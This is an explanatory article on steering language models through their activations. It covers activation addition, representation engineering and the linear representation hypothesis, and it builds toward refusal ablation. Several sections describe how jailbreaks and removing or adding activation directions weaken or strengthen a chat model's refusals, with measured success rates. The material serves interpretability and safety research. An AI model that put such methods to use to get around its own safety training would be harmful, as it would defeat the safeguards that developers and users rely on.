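# Steering refusal before refusal ablation: activation addition, representation engineering and contrastive activation addition

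## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction inside a language model?

Refusal is a chat model's trained tendency to decline requests it treats as harmful or out of bounds. For example, a user who asks for help with a burglary gets a short apology instead of a plan. Models learn this late in training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing, and at that stage it will continue a burglary manual as readily as a cookbook. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which include refusals for harmful requests.

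Researchers can study refusal by sending a model prompts and counting how often it declines, but they learn little this way about prompts nobody has tried. They also can't explain why a jailbreak works, meaning a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. When a model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the new wording hid the harm or the model detected the harm and complied anyway. This is a good reason to look at what happens inside the model.

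In 2023, three groups published related methods for steering language models. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, Andy Zou and colleagues representation engineering, and Nina Panickssery (then publishing as Nina Rimsky) and colleagues contrastive activation addition. All three groups relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode many high-level concepts as directions. Their ideas were the basis for refusal ablation, also called abliteration, which suppresses a model's refusals by removing one direction from its internal numbers.

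### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In LLaMA-2 7B, the list has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the running list at each token position the residual stream, and they call the numbers a network computes while processing text its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to score every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

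Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can also add a vector to the stream at one layer. Later layers receive this vector as if an earlier layer had added it.

A list of numbers is also an arrow from the origin, so we can measure how far it extends in a given direction. In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, let the direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the activation be h = (2, 1). Their dot product multiplies matching entries and sums them, giving 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Since v has length 1, this is the component of h along v. Adding 5v, which is (3, 4), changes the activation to (5, 5), and its component along v becomes 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. That component has risen by 5, while the part of the activation at right angles to v is still (0.8, −0.6).

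If v stood for "this text is in French", the component along v would measure how strongly the model represents the text as French, and adding 5v would push the model towards French. A vector added this way is called a steering vector, and the 5 is its multiplier. The arithmetic works for any v, even a random one, but whether some v stands for French, or for harm, depends on the model.

### From word arithmetic to superposition

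The first evidence came in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig examined the vectors that neural language models had learned for single words and found that some relations between words appeared as a roughly constant offset. For example, "queen" minus "king" was close to "woman" minus "man", so adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gave a vector near "queen". The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind and under 30% on a larger test.

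Researchers used linear probes to look for concepts in the activations of whole networks. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a text has some property. It computes w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the total is above zero, the probe predicts that the text has the property. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that one such probe could pick out true statements across diverse topics. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists this result among the main evidence for the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions.

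A failed probe can also mislead. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a model that had learned to continue records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong concept.

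Human writing involves far more than 4,096 concepts, so a model with 4,096-dimensional activations cannot give each concept its own dimension. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models use superposition, representing more concepts than they have dimensions. An activation is then a sum, h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, in which each v is the direction of one concept and each x is the strength of that concept in the text. The directions far outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, but high-dimensional space has room for a great many that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause little interference as long as any one text involves only a few of the concepts, but they still have an effect. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.05, adding 5 units of one raises the reading on the other by 0.25. Anyone who steers a model under superposition should therefore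 expect to disturb other concepts too.

### Three senses of "linear"

By 2023, researchers were using "linear" to mean several different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguished three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between pairs like "king" and "queen" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can recover the concept. In the intervention sense, for which the paper cited activation addition, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. The paper also showed how the three senses connect, at least at the model's final layer.

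Write λ for the final activation and γ(y) for the vector that the model holds for a candidate next word y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and everything else cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that all the male-to-female differences point in the same direction, γ̄, and differ only in length. Then for every such pair, the log-odds of the female word are a positive number times λ·γ̄, so γ̄ gives a linear probe that needs no training. This probe also avoids a problem with trained probes, which can pick up correlated concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French would partly detect maleness too. Pairs like "king" and "roi" avoid this because they differ only in language.

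To intervene on the model, Park and colleagues define another vector, λ̄, from pairs of contexts that change only the target concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that λ̄ has a positive dot product with γ̄ and a zero dot product with the word direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding a larger multiple of λ̄ to λ therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" further, without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

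So reading a concept and steering it use two vectors, γ̄ and λ̄, which may point in different directions. If we double the first entry of every activation in the toy model and halve the first entry of every word vector, all the dot products between activations and word vectors stay the same, and so does every prediction. But the steering vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8), while the weights that read the same concept become (0.3, 0.8). The steering vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) were perpendicular before this change, but their rescaled versions are not.

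An inner product is a rule for computing dot products, and so for measuring angles. Training optimizes only a model's predictions, which don't determine which inner product to use. Park and colleagues therefore looked for one that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, and arrived at ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The derivation assumes, for example, that knowing a randomly drawn word is French tells you little about whether it is male or female. Under this "causal inner product", γ̄ and λ̄ coincide. They would also coincide under a family of other inner products, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among these.

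"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" looked for directions in LLaMA-2 7B for 27 concepts, mostly grammar and vocabulary, such as verb endings, plurals, countries and capitals, and translations. It estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the vectors of paired words. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, word pairs left out of the average aligned with that direction much more than random pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction distinguished Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male-to-female direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely, and adding more of it moved "king" out of the top five.

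This is suggestive evidence about refusal at best, because each of these concepts shows in a single word, while refusal is a whole manner of answering. A 2025 follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues), extended the formal treatment to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal", but it too concerns what the next word is about. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) challenged the finding of perpendicular concepts, objecting that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance matrix encourages this further.

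The proofs also cover only the last step before the output, yet experimenters tend to get their best probing and steering results from the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Isha Agarwal and colleagues that covered refusal and traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness. In that study, layer 15 of a 28-layer model worked best. Why the middle layers should be more linear is still an open problem.

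### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that relies on how models learn and very little on their architecture. In their simplified picture, text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some of them, such as royalty, and leaves others, such as gender, for the next word to settle.

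One argument for linearity starts from probabilities. If gender is independent of everything else, a well-trained model must give the same male-to-female odds in every context that leaves gender open. Those odds depend on the dot product between the context's vector and a difference like γ(queen) − γ(king). All such differences must then have the same dot products with all such context vectors, so they must be parallel, at least within the space those vectors span.

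That condition is strict, and linear structure appeared in the simulations even without it, so Jiang and colleagues turned to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors. When a context fixes the gender, the wrong word should have a probability near zero, which requires a very large dot product. Training the model to do this implicitly trains it to separate "male" contexts from "female" ones. Gradient descent on this kind of task is known to settle on the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. Every word pair that differs only in gender poses the same task, so every pair's difference turns towards the same direction.

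In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means perfectly parallel. In LLaMA-2, differences between translated sentences aligned better with the matching differences between words than with unrelated ones, but far less closely than in the simulations. The theory shows that training can favour directions, but it does not predict which concepts get one. On that question, Lee and colleagues cite Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found linear structure for relations whose terms often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

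### Weekdays in a circle

Days of the week and months of the year are the best-known counterexamples to the idea that every concept is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They counted a feature as irreducible only if no rotation of the space splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they vary independently, so they count as two features. Days and months passed, and their activations lie in calendar order around a circle.

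The models also use these circles. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B solved 29. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average, the answer shifted almost as much as if they had swapped the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so finding a structure inside a model doesn't prove that the model can use it.

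The circle does limited harm to the hypothesis, because it lies in a flat plane and is therefore still linear in a looser sense, as Engels and colleagues say. They also found few other clear cases. Later work suggests that the circle is less smooth than it first looked. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) nudged activations around the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output barely changed near each day and then jumped in between, as one would expect of seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" lean towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the lean, but it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases like "very rainy" produced leans of similar size. They also found that clock time had a separate straight axis, almost perpendicular to the circle, and that steering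 off the ring towards "late" or "early" moved the model's predicted time by one to two hours.

Other exceptions are harder to reconcile with the idea that concepts are directions. Number representations in several models form a spiral. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, store a token's position in nested shells, encoding it by distance from the centre rather than by direction.

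### The hypothesis in late 2026

Language models represent some concepts as single directions, but they represent others as circles or spirals. Lee and colleagues, writing in September 2026, object that no experiment could refute the claim that only "some" concepts are directions, since any concept that fails the test can be counted as an exception. They propose that researchers specify the model, the place in that model, the concept and the test data. Researchers should also state whether the claim concerns the formation of a representation (a weighted sum of activations predicts the concept to within a stated error) or its use (changing the representation changes the output accordingly).

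Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, published the same month, go further and deny that there is a single hypothesis. A probe's weights and a steering vector are lists of the same length, and researchers routinely swap one for the other. But they are different kinds of object because they change differently when someone rewrites the model in new coordinates, as (0.3, 0.8) and (1.2, 0.8) did above. One of the paper's examples is the 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues that made refusal ablation famous. They added a refusal vector to activations, where its length matters, and also removed its direction from them, where length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, and the study reported them as support for a single refusal direction, but they are evidence for two different statements. Multipliers are also not directly comparable between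 methods, because activation addition leaves its vectors at their natural length and contrastive activation addition rescales them.

Superposition is also disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of the neurons (single computing units) in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along one fixed vector, so if these findings hold, concepts would still be directions, but the explanation of where those directions come from would change.

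Saying that refusal is a direction can mean any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that researchers can read the concept linearly, so that some weighted sum of activations separates, say, harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe that works on new prompts is enough to support this claim. The second is that adding the direction changes behaviour. Only an intervention can test this, because a model's activations may contain information that its later layers don't use. The strongest claim is that one direction accounts for the whole behaviour. Successful steering doesn't establish this, because adding a single direction might cause refusals in a model that normally produces them through several mechanisms.

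## How did activation addition steer a model with one pair of prompts?

Researchers were adding vectors to language models before 2023, but they had to search for each vector. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) worked with the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They chose a target sentence, started from a random vector, and used gradient descent to adjust it until adding it made the model produce that sentence. They did not change the model. The method recovered sentences almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle layers, even if only at the first token, but it mostly failed when they added the vector at the input or just before the output.

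Vectors that each reproduce one sentence were more useful when averaged. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. When they added 1.5 times the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland", the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Steering from positive to negative worked less well, and the same multiplier turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive text about bitter taste. Each new sentence also needed its own search for a vector.

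Alexander Turner's group first did without the search in a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the network sometimes went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner worked only when added. So even when a vector steers behaviour one way, its negative may not steer it the other way.

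### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, applied the same subtraction to language. Their method needs two prompts, with no labelled examples and no optimization. Most of their experiments used GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers for each token. To make the model more loving, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on "Love" and on "Hate". GPT-2 reads "Love" as one token and "Hate" as two ("H" and "ate"), so pad "Love" with a space to make the lengths match.
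2. Record the residual stream just before layer 6, at every token position of both prompts.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position. Both prompts begin with the same start-of-text token, where the difference is zero, so this leaves two vectors, one for each remaining position.
4. Multiply both vectors by 5.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, "I hate you because", and stop just before layer 6. Add the two vectors at the positions of "I" and "hate", then let the remaining layers run as usual.

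At each of those positions the new activation is

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h is the activation for the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations for "Love" and "Hate", and c is the multiplier. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The addition directly changes activations only at the start of the prompt. It affects later tokens through attention, which lets each position use information from earlier ones. Adding the vectors at the last token of the prompt reliably broke the syntax of the output, perhaps because the model predicts the next word from that position, with no later position to process the change first.

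With a multiplier of 10, an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, so it largely replaced them. Surprisingly, GPT-2-XL could still write sentences. A random vector as long as the same vector with a multiplier of 1 made little visible difference to the output, which suggests that the model tolerates noise but responds to particular directions.

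### Why subtract the opposite prompt?

Adding "Love" by itself failed. In one attempt, the steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk". This is probably because the activations for "Love" contain much more than love, including that the text is one word long and that the word is capitalized. If s is the part of the activations that "Love" and "Hate" share, and a and b are the parts particular to each, then adding five times the "Love" activations adds 5s + 5a, and the large 5s pushes the model in unintended directions. Adding five times the difference between the "Love" and "Hate" activations gives 5(s + a) − 5(s + b) = 5(a − b), so the shared part cancels.

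The second prompt helps to define the concept. Turner and colleagues also subtracted "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". The steered model brought up weddings more, even though both prompts mention weddings and the subtraction might have removed the topic. But a single pair can cancel only what its two prompts share, so any accidental difference between them stays in the vector. Later methods average over many pairs to reduce this problem.

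### What the experiments measured

The August 2023 preprint relied mainly on GPT-2-XL. Its clearest test used the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and a steering vector made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings", with a multiplier of 1. Turner and colleagues added the vector at each of the 48 layers in turn, generated 200 completions of 40 tokens per layer, and counted those containing at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". About 2% of unsteered completions contained one, compared with over 90% when the vector was added at layer 6, the best layer. The percentage declined at later layers. The effect was large, but the test covered only one prompt and one topic, and counting words does not show whether the text makes sense.

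To look for side effects, they tested the model with the wedding vector on ConceptNet, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts such as "A salad spinner is used to remove" (water). The correct answer appeared among the model's top guesses about as often with the vector as without it. This suggests that this one fairly mild vector did little harm to simple recall, but they did not test reasoning.

A 2024 revision added two newer models from Meta, OPT and LLaMA-3, and compared activation addition with other methods. In the toxicity test, the models continued prompts that tend to draw offensive text, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3, with some loss of fluency. Both drops were statistically significant, but the second was only about 5%.

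The sentiment test measured whether steering could make the continuation of a positive film review negative, or the reverse. In the table, success is the share of continuations that a classifier labelled with the target sentiment. Disfluency measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower is better.

| Method | Positive to negative: success | Disfluency | Negative to positive: success | Disfluency |
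|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| OPT, prompted | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.365 | 50.9 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.417 | 6.09 |
| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

FUDGE and PREADD-S are rival methods that adjust the model's next-word probabilities, not its activations. The revision claims state-of-the-art results on sentiment, but the table only partly supports this. On OPT, PREADD-S beat activation addition at steering both from negative to positive and from positive to negative, and FUDGE beat it from positive to negative. Activation addition has the top negative-to-positive score only because of its result on LLaMA-3, a newer model for which the table has no rival results.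 The rivals' published figures also came from different sampling settings. Activation addition does produce more fluent text than PREADD-S.

### Selected examples and failed vectors

For most demonstrations, the researchers generated three completions and printed the best. The "I hate you because" example was the best of thirty, since they wanted a dramatic change without profanity. They had also tried various prompt pairs until they found some that worked, and they left out one of twelve finished demonstrations because its completions were unimpressive. They disclosed all of this. The selection doesn't affect the wedding counts, but it makes the examples weak evidence of how often a new pair will work.

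Some pairs did not work. The group spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French, without finding one. Adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English text that described "appelle" as a mare. They also tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a particular scream, but got garbled text. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same pair in lower case had little effect, even though the lower-case vector was not unusually short. When they repeated five demonstrations on LLaMA-1-13B, three failed: the anger vector, a vector meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and one meant to stop the model talking about people getting hurt.

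Later research offers a partial explanation for why small changes in wording mattered. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only the activations used to build the vector, which substantially changed how often steering succeeded. The best vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour. It was not enough for the behaviour to appear somewhere in the text. A hand-written pair of short prompts may or may not capture such a moment, depending on the wording.

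### Is steering better than prompting?

A user can also simply ask a model to talk about weddings. Turner and colleagues argued in the revision that activation addition may bring out abilities that prompting cannot, and pointed to their better results. The evidence for this is weak. In the sentiment table, prompting OPT to be positive gave a lower success rate (0.365) than no intervention (0.445). OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so this is a poor test of what prompting can do.

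They had a better argument for the narrower claim that activation addition is not just a hidden prompt. Putting the word "weddings" before a text raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other subjects by 13%. The wedding vector left that perplexity almost unchanged, and it improved prediction of wedding-related text slightly more than the extra word did. This shows that the two mechanisms differ, but it doesn't show that steering works better than prompting, because someone who wanted wedding talk would write a less crude prompt.

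*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison, favoured prompting. It tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma-2, a Google model trained to follow instructions. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (C), addressing the instruction (I) and reading fluently (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any grade was zero, as when an answer mentioned the concept constantly but ignored the question.

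Prompting averaged 0.894. The method most similar to activation addition in the comparison averaged the activations of 72 examples with the concept, subtracted the average of 72 without it, and added the result to the model. It scored only 0.239, although it used far more data than a single pair of prompts. A method that Wu and colleagues trained for steering scored 0.543. Although the difference of averages steered poorly, it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept, slightly ahead of asking a language model.

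Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* had been unfair to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. With better selection and labelling, these directions came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute. This partial rebuttal does not change the ranking much, because LoRA had scored well below prompting.

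The gap between steering and prompting depends on how specific the goal is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested broad goals, such as expressing autonomy, and exact ones, such as using the word "self-authored". For broad personality goals on Gemma-2-9B, steering with a difference of averages scored 3.10 out of 4 and a plain prompt scored 2.99. For exact goals, steering scored 0.05 and the prompt 3.17. This fits the failures of activation addition, which could shift a mood or a topic but could not make the model follow the goose rule.

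Newer methods have narrowed the gap by imitating the effects of prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering for a short stretch, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the control and harms general ability less than steering throughout. Activation addition also changed only a few positions, though these were chosen for convenience.

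Prompting still did better than steering in the broadest test so far. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the two Gemma-2 models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No activation method made the models express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. The strength of steering can be adjusted, though, so users who accept the side effects can push a concept further than a prompt would.

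None of these benchmarks ran the original recipe with one pair of prompts, but there is little reason to think it would beat methods that use more data. The benchmarks also mostly tested behaviours that a chat model will adopt when told to, which favours prompting. Prompting might be much weaker against a behaviour like refusal, which developers train the model to maintain whatever the user writes.

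The activation addition experiments covered topic, sentiment and toxicity but not refusal, and GPT-2-XL and OPT had no refusal training. Toxicity scores don't measure refusal, because polite instructions for a burglary would score as harmless. In the revision, however, Turner and colleagues warned that if safety training only makes an unwanted behaviour improbable, without removing it from the model, changing the activations may get around that training.

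## Does a model register that a request is harmful, and can that signal control it?

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) measured harmfulness in a chat model's activations to find out whether a jailbreak hides the harm in a request or the model registers the harm and answers anyway. The experiment was part of a broader programme they proposed, called representation engineering, which would study high-level concepts such as honesty or harm directly in a model's activations, without first working out what each neuron does, and then change the model's behaviour through the same activations.

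### How linear artificial tomography works

Zou and colleagues named their reading method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. It has three steps:

1. Choose texts that vary in the concept, and put each into a template that makes the model consider it. For happiness, the template asks the model to consider the happiness in a scenario and stops just before the answer.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations, usually at the last token, where the model is about to respond.
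3. Put the texts into pairs, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, rescale the differences, and find their first principal component. This is the reading vector.

The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in which they are most spread out. Suppose activations have only two entries, and four pairs of texts give the differences (1, 0.1), (−1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (−1, −0.1). These points vary much more in the first entry than in the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0). If the texts in each pair differ mainly in harmfulness, this direction should represent harmfulness.

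The differences need to point both ways, some from harmless to harmful and some the reverse. Principal component analysis measures spread around the average, so if every difference ran from harmless to harmful, subtracting the average would remove most of the concept. For example, if the only differences were (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), subtracting their average, (1, 0), would leave spread only along the second entry.

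The method finds a line without using labels, but it needs some labelled examples to decide which end of the line means "more" and which layer to use. To read a new text, researchers take the dot product of its activation with the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough, so accidental differences matter less than in activation addition, which uses a single pair, but they can still distort the result. Zou and colleagues reported that a small share of random samples gave much worse vectors, because the widest spread came from some superficial feature of the texts. Their reading vector for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer.

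### Four kinds of evidence

Since a model may not use everything that researchers can read from its activations, Zou and colleagues distinguished four kinds of evidence:

- Correlation: the reading predicts the concept in new texts.
- Manipulation: strengthening or weakening the reading changes the model's behaviour, so it has a causal effect.
- Termination: removing the component makes the model perform worse, which suggests that the model needs it.
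- Recovery: after researchers remove the concept entirely, putting this component back restores performance, which suggests that the component is sufficient.

Most experiments in the paper provide only the first two kinds of evidence. An experiment on utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it, best shows why the distinction matters. Zou and colleagues compared five ways of computing a utility direction for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. To test correlation, they used each direction to pick the better of two scenarios. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle, had the model continue each one with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the first continuation was more positive. To test termination, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

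Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave the direction that classified best, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", as in activation addition, classified and steered well, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference between the average activations of good and bad scenarios did best overall. So even a very accurate harmfulness probe would not show that the signal affects whether a model refuses.

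### Adding, amplifying and removing

Zou and colleagues used three operations to change an activation R with a vector v. Addition gives R′ = R + v, or R − v to weaken the concept. The piece-wise rule gives

R′ = R + sign(R·v)v

where sign(R·v) is 1 if the dot product is positive and −1 if it is negative. Projection removes the component of R along v, and the utility experiment used it to test whether the model needed the concept.

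Suppose v = (1, 0) represents harmfulness and a harmless request has the activation R = (−2, 1). Adding v gives (−1, 1), which moves the request towards the harmful side. The piece-wise rule instead subtracts v, because the dot product R·v = −2 is negative, and gives (−3, 1), which is further from the harmful side. For a harmful request at (2, 1), both operations give (3, 1). The piece-wise rule thus amplifies the model's existing representation of a request as harmful or harmless, provided that zero is the boundary between the two.

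A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues also tried computing a new vector for each input, by running the model on it with two opposite instructions and taking the difference between the activations. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 35.9% without steering, 38.8% with a variant of activation addition, 42.4% with a reading vector and 54.0% with the input-specific vectors. The input-specific vectors needed more than three times the computation. As an alternative that needs less computation, Zou and colleagues trained small additions to the model's weights to produce similar activations, and the model scored 47.5%.

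### The harmfulness experiment

To study harmfulness, Zou and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They computed a reading vector from 64 harmful instructions paired with 64 benign ones, and it distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. They then applied two jailbreaks, one written by hand and one generated automatically. The handwritten jailbreak got past Vicuna's refusals about half the time and the automatic one in the vast majority of cases, but the vector's accuracy stayed above 90%. They concluded that the model still registered the harm and that something else must explain why it complied.

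High accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the harmful and benign instructions came from different collections and so also differed in topic and wording. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained a simple classifier on the words of similar prompts, without using any model's activations. On new prompts from the same sources, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96 to 98% of the time.

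Zou and colleagues also tested whether the vector could control refusal on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. In the table, a benign request counts as refused if the model did not follow it.

| Control | No jailbreak: harmful refused | Benign refused | Hand-written jailbreak: harmful refused | Benign refused | Automatic jailbreak: harmful refused | Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
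| None | 99% | 6% | 65% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Addition | 99% | 14% | 78% | 5% | 81% | 8% |
| Piece-wise rule | 99% | 12% | 84% | 4% | 83% | 8% |

Under the automatic attack, addition raised refusal of harmful requests from 16% to 81%, and the piece-wise rule raised it to 83%, a difference of about five prompts out of 250. Both raised refusal of benign requests from 2% to 8%. Without a jailbreak, the model already refused 99% of harmful requests, so there was nothing to gain, but addition more than doubled refusal of benign ones. The piece-wise rule should have avoided these extra refusals of benign requests, but it mostly didn't.

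These results show that the vector causally affects refusal, but not that it represents harm. Vicuna normally refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and follows nearly all the benign ones, so a vector computed from the two groups could represent harm, refusal or both. In another experiment, a "happiness" vector raised LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's compliance with harmful requests, which suggests that refusal depends on more than perceived harm.

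### Do jailbreaks weaken the signal?

Results from two jailbreaks and one model are limited evidence that the harmfulness signal survives attack. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts and studied seven models, including a version of Vicuna-13B. They computed the harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the original words, which controls for wording better than pairing unrelated instructions.

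Their results go against the simple version of the 2023 claim. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks clearly lowered the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction. Vicuna-13B showed the largest drop of the four models they compared most closely. But the size of the drop did not predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. One of the two jailbreak types that lowered the reading most succeeded in only 33% of attempts on Vicuna-13B.

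Ball and colleagues then estimated how much of a jailbreak's effect comes from hiding harm. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it makes to a model's activations, then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Vicuna-13B, an average of 2% of those attacks still succeeded, compared with 48% when they first removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vector. On MPT-7B, removing that component made little difference (5% succeeded with it and 7% without it). Hiding harm seems to be a large part of how these jailbreaks work on most models, but not all of it.

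This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier accuracy figure. Suppose harmful prompts have an average reading of 10 and harmless ones 2, and a jailbreak lowers both by 6. The new averages are 4 and −4, so a classifier can still separate the groups. But the harmful prompts' average is now close to that of harmless prompts without the jailbreak, which may be too low to trigger a refusal.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

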